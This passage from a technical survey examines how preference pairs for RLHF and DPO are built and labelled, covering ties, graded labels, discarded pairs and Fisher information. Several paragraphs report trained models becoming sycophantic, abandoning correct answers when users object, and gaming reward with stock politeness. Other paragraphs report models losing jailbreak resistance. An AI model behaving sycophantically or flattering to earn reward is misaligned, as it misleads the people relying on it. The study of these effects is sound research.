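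The label is wrong if a revision introduces a mistake or only adds padding. In the researchers' example, the revision correctly changes a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three. But it also adds a remark about Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital, which doesn't help a user who wanted help with a table. A policy trained on this pair may learn to add such remarks as well as to count correctly.

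For comparison, the researchers made pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising Llama's. In both kinds of pair, they labeled GPT-4-turbo's response as preferred because it came from the stronger model. A third set paired two of Llama's own answers, and GPT-4-turbo judged which was better. The researchers trained Llama with DPO and with APO-zero, a loss designed to raise the probability of preferred responses and lower that of rejected ones. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Word overlap is the number of tokens the two responses share divided by the number that appear in either.

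| Preferred and rejected responses | Word overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision, Llama's answer | 43% | −1.7 and +2.8 | +2.9 and +4.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo's new answer, Llama's answer | 24% | −6.9 and −4.4 | −2.7 and −12.0 |
| Better and worse of two Llama answers | 39% | +0.6 and +2.7 | 0.0 and +2.2 |

The new answers damaged the policy under both losses, even though supervised fine-tuning on the same answers slightly improved it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the harm to differences between the responses that were unrelated to quality. The revised pairs avoided most of the damage, which is good evidence for keeping edits small. But revisions beat judged pairs of Llama's own answers only with APO-zero. With DPO, they did worse on one version of the benchmark and about equally well on the other. The revisions were also far from minimal, since they overlapped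 with the originals only slightly more than two independent Llama answers did with each other.

Developers can also build a pair by making a good answer worse. For example, an editor could take a correct explanation of why leaves turn red and insert the claim that frost is the cause, leaving everything else unchanged. The original answer then becomes the preferred response. Geng and colleagues mention such targeted corruptions as a possible source of training pairs. The label is wrong if the edit happens to correct a mistake in the original, and it means little if the edit changes nothing that matters to the user. If the insertion is clumsy, the policy can learn to avoid sentences that don't fit their surroundings without learning anything about frost.

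### Narrowing the gap from round to round

In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked the policy for one answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves a lower score, then labelled the first as preferred. They varied the contrast between the two answers during training. They avoided using the policy as a judge because Mistral-7B gave about 80% of its own responses the same score, 4 out of 5.

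In their experiments, the lower score was 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 7 in the third, although their description of the method gives 9 as an example for the third round. They raised the score because, they reasoned, a policy soon learns to recognise obvious differences and then needs finer ones. A separate reward model rated the responses requested at the higher score as better on average, and the gap narrowed over the rounds.

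With this schedule, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.4% after the first round to 25.9% after the third. With the lower score fixed at 3, it was 23.7% after the third round. The 2.2-point difference favours narrowing the gap, but is small enough to be due to chance.

Labelling by source also becomes less reliable as the gap narrows. If the averages are 2 spreads apart in the first round and 0.5 apart in the third, the share of wrong labels rises from 8% to 36%. An annotator could prevent some of these errors by labelling the later rounds. Yang and colleagues propose something similar for strong judges, using responses that are deliberately closer in quality than two random draws.

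### The danger of teaching shortcuts

With labels by source, a policy can learn the sources' styles instead of quality, as some of the experiments with pooled responses showed. Let P₊(y) and P₋(y) be the probabilities that the preferred and rejected sources write response y. As Blank and colleagues point out, the reward that best fits labels by source is

reward(y) = log(P₊(y) / P₋(y))

Suppose 50% of the weaker model's answers contain the false claim that frost turns leaves red, compared with 5% of the stronger model's. Suppose also that 50% of the stronger model's answers use bullet points, compared with 5% of the weaker model's. If the two features are independent, avoiding the frost mistake and using bullet points each raise this reward by 2.9.

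Geng and colleagues showed how much a policy can exaggerate such a difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote about six bold section headings per response before they trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Afterward it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. This supports their view that policies learn from the differences between paired responses, but it also means that a policy would exaggerate any useless habit that distinguishes one source of responses from the other.

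The differences need not be visible in individual pairs. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They tested 11 ways of objecting on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had first answered correctly. The 7B Olmo 3 model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward. Training only on the pairs that prefer Qwen3-32B's response to Qwen3-0.6B's raised the rate to 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

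No example in the preference data showed a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Only 4% of the examples had several turns, and an automatic search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. But Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and that tendency apparently left traces throughout its ordinary responses. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast with the weaker model was an important cause.

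The size rule can also favor the worse model. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 58% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), while the 1.5B version resisted 71%. Training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered its resistance from 90% to 75%. Geng and colleagues attribute the drop to the 3B model's lower resistance, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Tülu's resistance also fell, to 82%, with a Llama 3.2 pair in which the 3B model resisted more jailbreaks than the 1B version.

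Having an annotator label the pairs reduces these problems but does not remove them. Judged pairs from the large pool raised Olmo 3's sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset did. Blank and colleagues suggest that drawing preferred responses from many models dilutes the habits of the most sycophantic ones. But AI judges also have their own biases. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, the resulting policy's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the policy trained with the size rule.

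Contrast pairs can also teach more than style. The 3B-over-1.5B pairs raised Tülu's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 31 to 43, and learning to use bullet points probably wouldn't produce that gain on its own. Some useful lessons may still look like shortcuts. For example, in some pairs the 3B model wrote out its reasoning while the 1.5B model gave only an answer, and a policy that copies this habit may solve more problems without learning any new mathematics.

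Developers can remove some shortcuts before training by constructing the pairs carefully. Yang and colleagues deleted many references to politeness from their prompts after the policy learned to earn more reward by starting most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". Xu and colleagues discarded responses that included their own score, such as "here is a 10-score answer", which would have revealed the label. Developers can also test both source models for unwanted behaviour before building the pairs. Across 15 policies trained on different model pairs, the log ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates.

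Such tests cover only behaviour that someone thinks to measure. Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the company Goodfire searched Olmo 3's preference data for changes in behaviour that training on it was likely to cause. Goodfire traced part of the model's increased compliance with harmful requests to pairs whose preferred response encouraged compliance. It also found that training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

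## Tie options, graded labels and discarded pairs

No sampling rule removes all near ties. When a near tie reaches an annotator, the developer can require a choice, allow the answer "tie", ask how much better the preferred response is, or leave the pair out of training. These options determine what a model can learn from the pair, though they don't change the quality gap between the responses.

### What each kind of label keeps and loses

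Suppose response A is better than response B by a fifth of the annotator's typical error. An annotator who has to choose will pick A 58% of the time. This slight preference is visible in the totals if many people judge the pair, but not in a single forced label.

A tie label records that the annotator saw little difference between the responses, but it loses their slight preference for A. A grade such as "slightly better" keeps both the direction and the strength of the preference, although people use grades differently and need extra time to assign them. Dropping the pair keeps a nearly random label out of training, but the developer loses the prompt, the two responses and whatever they paid for the label.

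A tie option also makes the remaining labels more accurate. In the earlier example of two responses from one policy, with a spread of 1 and an annotator error of 1, 20% of forced labels are wrong. If the annotator answers "tie" whenever the perceived difference is below 0.5, 23% of pairs become ties and the mislabel rate on the rest falls to 13%. This also loses some useful information, since a forced choice would have been right on 58% of those ties. Only about 45% of the ties have a true gap below 0.5. In the others, the true gap was wider, but the annotator's error brought the perceived difference below 0.5.

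### How a tie option changes measured agreement

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, describe an agreement test on 209 pairs of responses written by Baichuan2-13B. A group of trained experts and a group hired from the general public marked the first response in each pair as better than the second ("good"), equal to it ("same") or worse ("bad"). The groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and opposite answers on 4.5%. Counting only pairs marked "good" or "bad" raised agreement to 77% and opposite answers to 6.5%.

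Those last two figures add up to only 83.5%, so one group must have answered "same" on some of the remaining pairs. The researchers probably removed the pairs that one particular group had marked "same". On pairs where both groups chose a response, they agreed 92% of the time (77 / 83.5). The same annotations can therefore yield an agreement rate of 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how the researcher counts ties.

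A forced choice would have given a different agreement rate. The published rates imply that both groups picked a side on roughly 120 pairs. If their forced choices on the remaining pairs had been random, overall agreement would have been about 74%. That is close to 70%, but the two figures have different baselines, because people guessing at random agree half of the time with two options and about a third of the time with three.

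How often annotators use a tie option depends on the responses, the annotators and their instructions. For *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four people judged each of 1,752 comparisons between a response from Llama-3.1-405B and one from another model. They could answer "tie" if they could not distinguish the two in quality, and did so 4.9% of the time. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) counted 29.4% ties in a public collection of Chatbot Arena votes, which also compare different models. The *HREF* annotators had passed a qualification test and spent about three minutes on each comparison, while Arena voters are ordinary visitors to a website.

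Annotators for *HREF* chose few ties but still often disagreed. An annotator matched the most common answer among the other three only 67% of the time, ranging from 59.5% on open questions to 74.3% on reasoning about numerical data. Annotators evidently preferred one response on many pairs that others judged differently. A tie option cannot identify pairs on which annotators hold firm but opposite preferences, or pairs on which they confidently overlook a mistake.

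### Two statistical models of ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties. Statisticians have extended it to include them in two well-known ways, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies both to language models. In the formulas below, d is the reward difference r(A) − r(B).

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that judges have a threshold of perception, α. The annotator perceives d with some random error and picks a side only if the perceived difference exceeds α in one direction or the other:

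P(A preferred) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

When the threshold α is 0, ties have zero probability and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. A larger α makes ties more likely at every value of d.

Roger Davidson took a different starting point in 1970. He required that a tie option leave the odds between A and B unchanged, and that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two wins. This gives

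P(A preferred) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(B preferred) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν)

where the tie parameter ν sets how common ties are. (Chen and colleagues write 2ν in place of ν, so their parameter is half as large.)

If ν = 1 and the responses are equally good, d is 0, all three terms in the denominator equal 1, and annotators call a tie 33% of the time. If A is instead better by 2, the terms are 2.72, 0.37 and 1, which add up to 4.09. Annotators then pick A 67% of the time, pick B 9% of the time and call a tie 24% of the time. The odds of A over B are still 7.4 to 1, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

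A Rao-Kupper threshold of 0.69 also gives 33% ties between equal responses, but the two models diverge as the gap grows:

| Reward difference | Davidson: A, tie, B | Rao-Kupper: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 79%, 15%, 6% |
| 4 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 96%, 3%, 1% |

Under Davidson's model, a tie option improves a dataset's overall accuracy only because close pairs become ties more often than clear ones do. The remaining labels are no more accurate at any given gap. Under the Rao-Kupper model, accuracy also rises at each gap. At a gap of 2, annotators who pick a side are right 93% of the time, compared with 88% without a tie option. An annotator who answers "tie" out of boredom, regardless of the gap, would fit neither model.

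### Training a policy on ties

Both models depend only on the difference in reward, so they work with DPO. Chen and colleagues replace d with the policy's implicit margin, m. In the Rao-Kupper version, the loss for a pair with a winner is

−log σ(m − α)

and the loss for a tied pair is

−log[ (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α) ]

The loss for a tie is lowest when m is 0, so training on a tie narrows any margin between the two responses. Davidson's model does the same, but more gently. It sets the probability of a tie to ν times the square root of P(A preferred) · P(B preferred), so the loss for a tie is the average of the losses for a label favouring A and a label favouring B, plus a constant.

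Ordinary DPO lacks this mechanism. If a tied pair is given an arbitrary winner, DPO keeps widening the margin in the winner's favour. Guo and colleagues give an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had scored two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois at 8.5 each, but the dataset marks one of them as preferred. The main difference is that the preferred answer ends with a statement of 95% confidence, so training on this pair with DPO would make such statements slightly more likely.

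Chen and colleagues tested the new losses on two translation tasks and a summarization task. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, the researchers trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each prompt as tied.

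Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training lowered performance on all three tasks. With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, policies trained on both clear and tied pairs reached about the same peak performance as policies trained by DPO on clear pairs alone. They also stayed closer to the reference model in terms of KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

This stronger pull toward the reference model follows from the mathematics of DPO. If annotators prefer one response with probability p, the ideal implicit margin is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half. At a margin of 0, the trained policy should keep the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Even ordinary DPO stayed closer to the reference model when tied pairs were present, because their labels pushed the policy in conflicting directions. The effect was strongest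 in translation, where half of the pairs were ties.

The tie loss pulls the margin between two responses toward 0, but it does not keep either response's probability from falling. If training makes both responses a hundred times less likely, their margin is still 0 and the loss does not change, so there is no guarantee that the policy will keep producing either one.

The methods differed most clearly on new translation pairs. The table shows the average implicit margin and its standard deviation, with β = 0.1.

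| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A margin of 5 in either direction corresponds to more than 99% confidence, so the policy trained only on clear pairs assigned near-certain preferences to many pairs whose responses were almost equal. This did not make its translations worse, but it would matter to a developer who used the policy's implicit rewards to label the next round of data.

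All of these ties came from an automatic metric or from DPO itself. A small implicit margin is weak evidence of a small quality gap, so some of the "tied" summaries may have differed considerably in quality. The tied pairs also added to the training data, whereas a developer with a fixed budget might have to drop clear pairs to include them.

### *TODO* and the value of human ties

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a fixed number of UltraFeedback pairs, 20,000, and replaced up to 30% of them with pairs that had equal GPT-4 scores. Their method, also called TODO, uses the same loss as Chen and colleagues' Rao-Kupper version but lowers the threshold α from 1.1 to 0.5. At that threshold, equal responses tie about a quarter of the time. The table shows results on MT Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored from 1 to 10.

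| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO usually beat DPO, but much of its advantage has little to do with ties. With Mistral, its lead was largest when the data contained no ties. On clear pairs, TODO is effectively DPO with a fixed target. It trains the policy to prefer the better response by more than α, which gives each pair more weight. Adding ties made Mistral steadily worse under both methods. Llama 3 did best with 20% ties, but the difference could easily be noise on a benchmark of 80 conversations.

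In another set of runs with Mistral, the source of the ties seemed to matter. When 17% of the Chatbot Arena training pairs were ones that human voters had judged to be ties, TODO picked the preferred response in 78.5% of test pairs, up from 76.8% without ties. With ties based on equal UltraFeedback scores, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%. Human ties may be more informative, since two responses can receive the same score because the scale is coarse. But the test sets had only about 1,500 pairs, too few to establish differences of this size.

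The threshold α also has to be chosen carefully. Without ties in the UltraFeedback data, TODO's training broke down at thresholds of 0.8 and above, although Chen and colleagues trained without this problem at 1.1. The coefficient β probably explains the difference, because the policy must change the relative log-probability of the two responses by α/β to reach a margin of α. Guo and colleagues used β = 0.01, so a threshold of 0.8 required a change of 80, while a threshold of 1.1 with β = 0.1 requires a change of only 11.

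### Learning from the strength of a preference

A graded label gives the developer more to work with than "A", "B" or "tie". For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta built the grades into the loss of its reward models:

−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − k )

where k is a target that depends on the annotator's grade. In the larger of two versions, k was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better or unsure". Suppose the preferred response already scores 1 point higher. The gradient has a weight of 0.27 when k is 0 and 0.88 when k is 3, so the reward model keeps working on a clear pair long after it has the order right.

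Meta compared both versions against the ordinary loss. The table shows the share of held-out helpfulness pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotator.

| Targets, from clearest to closest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
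| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The larger targets helped most on the clearest pairs and slightly reduced agreement on the closest ones. They also pushed scores toward two extremes, which Meta noted could cause problems for reinforcement learning. The gains are small, perhaps because this loss changes little for near ties. A target of 0 leaves the ordinary loss in place, which still trains the reward model to fit a nearly random winner. A tie loss would instead train it to give the two responses similar scores.

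Later work has looked for better evidence of preference strength than one person's grade. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, that is, whether A's lead over B is greater than C's lead over D. The policy's current implicit margin on the weaker pair then becomes the target for the stronger pair. The weaker pair receives no update from that comparison, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by reversing its preference on that pair, which would lower the target.

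In one experiment, GPT-4.1 made these judgments for 5,000 UltraFeedback preferences, each matched at random with others. It labeled 7.9% of the matches as ties, which the researchers dropped. A reward model scored the resulting policy's answers higher than those of ordinary DPO in 62.2% of comparisons. The figure was 56.9% when the targets were differences in UltraFeedback scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the new method led score-based targets by less than a point, well within the margin of error.

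Random matching also reduces the influence of near ties, which may explain part of the gain. Only the stronger preference in each match produces an update, so a preference at the 10th percentile of strength produces an update in a tenth of its matches, compared with nine tenths for a preference at the 90th percentile. The researchers also tried a version that gave every preference equal representation. It predicted labels with 80% accuracy, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO, but wrote worse answers than the random version. Its accuracy did not fall when they replaced the strength judgments with coin flips, so the higher accuracy probably came from how they sampled the matches.

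Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank whole groups of comparisons by strength. Let s₁ to sₖ be the reward model's score margins for a group, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest. Training raises the probability of that order, which is the product over all positions j of

e^(sⱼ) / (e^(sⱼ) + e^(sⱼ₊₁) + … + e^(sₖ) + 1)

The final 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a margin of 0, ranked last. Including it trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher in every comparison, as well as to rank the comparisons by strength. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to σ(s₁), the Bradley-Terry probability.

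Only the order within a group matters, so the measure of strength can be crude. The researchers tried three measures on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair. The table shows how much each measure changed accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, compared with ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

| Measure of strength | Effect on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 points |
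| The annotator's own grade, "clear" or "slight" | +0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Time the annotator took | Poor results |

With agreement, the reward model also matched ordinary training using about 30% fewer pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that grades helped little because people rate their own certainty unreliably and because a two-level grade cannot rank many comparisons against each other. Response times may have failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to fill in reasons and category ratings.

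The comparison gives agreement an advantage, because agreement draws on four people's judgments while a grade reflects one person's. Four labels per pair cost as much as single labels on four times as many pairs, and the experiment does not show which is the better use of money. Low agreement can mean that the two responses are nearly tied or that people's tastes differ. For a reward model that gives one score for all users, it is reasonable to treat both as small differences.

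### How developers discard close pairs

Discarding close pairs was already common in 2024. The Llama 3 report, quoted by Chen and colleagues, describes training with DPO only on pairs in which annotators had graded the preferred response "better" or "significantly better", and discarding pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, which leaves out the closer pairs without anyone labelling them.

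The recent open projects described earlier also avoid close pairs. CantoneseLLM v2 dropped pairs with narrow score margins, Olmo 3 widened the gap between responses by design, and Melikidze and colleagues' DeltaUCB selects for a wide gap before the judge sees either response. Selecting pairs before labelling saves money but leaves no record of how many close pairs the policy would have produced.

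A milder alternative is to give close pairs less influence. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* cites a loss that multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by its grade and that outperformed Llama 2's targets. A pair graded 3 counts three times as much as a pair graded 1, and a pair graded 0 has no influence.

The method in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does not require graded labels. It sets a larger target for pairs on which the policy already has a wide margin and a smaller one for pairs on which it does not. The paper shows that this resembles label smoothing, which gives some weight to the opposite label, with more smoothing on ambiguous pairs. Adding the method to SimPO raised Qwen-2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%. The risk is that a clear pair may have a narrow margin because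 the policy has not yet learned it. The method would then reduce the weight of a correct label where it would help training most.

### How discarding changes the prompts and skills in the data

Dropping close pairs also changes the mix of prompts in the dataset, even if the developer did not intend this. In the earlier dataset, half of the prompts have a quality spread of 0.3 and half have a spread of 1.38. If a developer could identify and drop every pair with a gap below 0.5, 24% of the pairs from narrow-spread prompts would remain, compared with 80% of those from wide-spread prompts. The narrow-spread prompts would shrink from half of the dataset to 23%.

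For tasks with right and wrong answers, prompts that the policy always or never solves are dropped, and those that remain are mostly ones it solves about half of the time. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's sample of six responses per prompt, dropping every prompt whose responses did not differ in compliance would remove half of IFEval. All six responses succeeded on four fifths of the prompts that would be removed.

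Losing prompts the policy has mastered may be harmless, or even efficient, if the policy keeps the skill. Losing prompts the policy cannot solve matters more, because the developer may mistake a missing skill for one that needs no further training. For those prompts, better responses from another model would help more than any treatment of ties.

Keeping only pairs with the top two grades can also remove many examples of skills that show up as small differences. A factual error usually produces a wide gap, while a better rhythm in a poem or a slightly kinder tone may earn only "slightly better", so the rule will favour correcting errors over such refinements. If the people who judge medical answers grade more cautiously than those who judge recipes, the rule also removes more medical pairs, even if the quality gaps are equal.

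Score thresholds create the same problem when a reward model's scores vary more on some subjects than on others. A developer can reduce it by dropping the fifth of pairs with the closest scores in each subject, instead of applying one cutoff to all subjects. This keeps the balance between subjects, but the remaining pairs in each subject will still overrepresent prompts whose responses vary more in score.

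### The case for keeping ties

Chen and colleagues object that discarding pairs wastes labels that developers have already paid for. With a spread of 0.3, for example, a developer who drops pairs with a gap below 0.5 pays for about four labels for each one kept. A tie label can make some of the dropped pairs usable, and it keeps their prompts in the dataset.

Ties also give a policy examples of two different answers being equally good, which clear pairs cannot. A policy trained only on winners and losers lacks these examples, which is consistent with the extreme margins it assigned to close translations. Tie labels could therefore help preserve variety. If a river and a weaver are equally good metaphors for time, a forced label pushes the policy toward one of them, while a tie leaves their relative probability unchanged.

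But a tie label doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were bad, and the tie losses treat the two cases alike. Two equally wrong explanations of autumn leaves would keep their relative probability, just as two equally good ones would. A developer could separate the two cases by offering "both good" and "both bad" as answers and using the tie loss only for the first.

The experiments so far support training on ties only with a loss designed for them, and the main benefit they show is a policy that stays closer to its reference model. On this evidence, developers who use ordinary DPO do better to leave ties out of the training set. They can still keep the tied pairs in the stored dataset, labeled as ties, to use with a different loss and to track how often annotators could not tell the policy's responses apart.

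## How much information a near tie carries

According to the standard statistical theory of comparisons, when the responses in two pairs differ equally in content, a label on the pair closer to a tie is more informative. Developers who discard close pairs treat these nearly random labels as nearly worthless. Whether the theory is a reason to keep near ties depends on what the tied responses contain, what the developer wants to learn and what kinds of mistakes annotators make.

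### The Fisher information of one label

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the reward difference d between two responses from repeated labels. Fisher information measures how much each label contributes. After n labels, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1 / √(n × information). The information is the squared slope of the win probability p, divided by the variance of the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model the slope and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so

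information about d = p(1 − p)

The gaps below are in units of s, the size of the annotator's error.

| Quality gap | Better response wins | Information per label | Standard error after 100 labels | Labels that match 100 labels on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 | about 1,400 |

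A label on an exact tie is a coin flip, but the win rate is most sensitive to d there. Raising d from 0 to 0.2 moves the win rate from 50% to 55%, while raising it from 4 to 4.2 moves it only from 98.2% to 98.5%. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which one learns little about how good either player is.

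Finding out which of two nearly tied responses is better still takes many labels. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap when the gap is small. A majority of three labels is right 96% of the time at a gap of 2, but reaching 95% at a gap of 0.2 takes about 270 labels. A single label on a near tie is therefore valuable mainly because it helps score other responses.

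### Equal quality reached by different means

A reward model can apply a label to other responses because it scores them by features they share. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, and training estimates the weights. One label then contributes the information matrix

p(1 − p) · (φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ

so the information about any combination of weights is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the responses in the corresponding features. If two responses have the same features, the second factor is 0 and the label teaches nothing, however close the pair.

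Suppose two explanations of why leaves turn red can differ in accuracy and clarity, and each point of either adds 1 to the reward. The developer does not know these two weights. The last two columns below show how much information there is about their scale (raising both by the same proportion) and their relative worth (raising one and lowering the other by the same amount).

| A's lead in accuracy | A's lead in clarity | Quality gap | Information about scale | Information about relative worth |
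|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.28 | 0 |

The top two rows are both exact ties. In the first, the explanations are nearly identical. In the second, one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Pairs like the second are the strongest case for near ties, because labels on them are the best way to learn how much clarity annotators would give up for accuracy. But two responses sampled from the same policy often look more like the first row, as the high similarity between Mistral's own responses suggested.

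In their theory of pair selection, Han and colleagues make the related assumption that every prompt has some candidate responses whose features differ clearly. If the responses are all near-duplicates, some aspects of the reward remain unknown no matter how many labels the developer buys.

Neither tie provides information about scale. Along a direction whose relative weights are already known, the difference in features is proportional to the gap, so the information about scale is

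d² · p(1 − p)

The information a comparison carries about the scale of the rewards is 0 at a tie, 0.20 at a gap of 1, and 0.42 at a gap of 2. It peaks at 0.44 near a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4. A developer who only wants to rank responses doesn't need to know the scale, but it matters in DPO and classical RLHF, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty β. A developer who underestimates the scale will train a policy that changes too little.

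### What annotator errors do to the argument

The term p(1 − p) already accounts for the high mislabel rate of near ties. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model mislabels 45% of pairs with a gap of 0.2, and those labels still carry almost the maximum information. Mislabeling is therefore an argument against near ties only if annotators make errors beyond those the model predicts.

Suppose the annotator also presses the wrong button in a fraction f of cases, whatever the pair. The recorded win rate becomes q = f + (1 − 2f)p, and the information becomes

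(1 − 2f)² · p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q))

| Quality gap | No extra errors | 20% of labels flipped | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.060 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0007 | 96% |

Careless flips that occur at the same rate for every pair do more damage to wide pairs, which are informative mainly through rare upsets. At a gap of 4, the worse response wins 2% of the time without flips and 21% with them, so almost all recorded upsets come from flips. The best gap for learning the scale also falls, from 2.4 to about 1.7, which strengthens the case for close pairs.

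The case against near ties holds only if labelling errors are concentrated on close pairs. Suppose annotators judge wide pairs carefully but sometimes guess when a pair looks close. They would have to guess on about 35% of ties before a tie's label carried no more information than the label on a pair with a gap of 2 and the same difference in features. That much guessing is plausible for tired annotators paid by the item. AI judges have a similar weakness, since they favour a response for its position most strongly on close pairs.

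Attention can also vary from pair to pair, as when annotators overlook an error in a fluent answer. Low attention corresponds to a large s, and Xing shows that the information about the true gap is p(1 − p) / s². An annotator with a third as much attention provides a ninth of the information. Selecting pairs with even splits will therefore pick up pairs with hidden differences as well as true near ties, and collecting more labels from equally inattentive annotators is a poor way to expose a hidden error.

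Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators are right about each pair. In an example from the paper, responses A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C only 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs ranks B above A.

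Systematic taste is a more serious problem than carelessness. If annotators value bullet points as much as one unit of quality, a response with bullet points wins 73% of comparisons with an equally good response without them. The Fisher information falls only from 0.250 to 0.197, but it is now information about quality and bullet points combined. Xing shows that a consistent taste fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so ordinary labels cannot reveal it, however many are collected. At a gap of 4, the better response wins at least 95% of the time with or without bullet points. Pairs with wide gaps therefore have fewer wrong labels, but they carry less information about everything, including the annotators' taste.

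### Choosing pairs by their information

Statisticians have long used Fisher information to plan experiments. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about all the weights. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains that the best design for this model is only locally optimal, meaning that it depends on the rewards the experiment is meant to measure. Some designs remove this dependence by assuming that annotators are indifferent between all options. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every pair and only the differences in features matter, as *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes. Active learning avoids the assumption by labelling a batch of pairs, refitting the reward model and using its estimates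 to choose the next batch.

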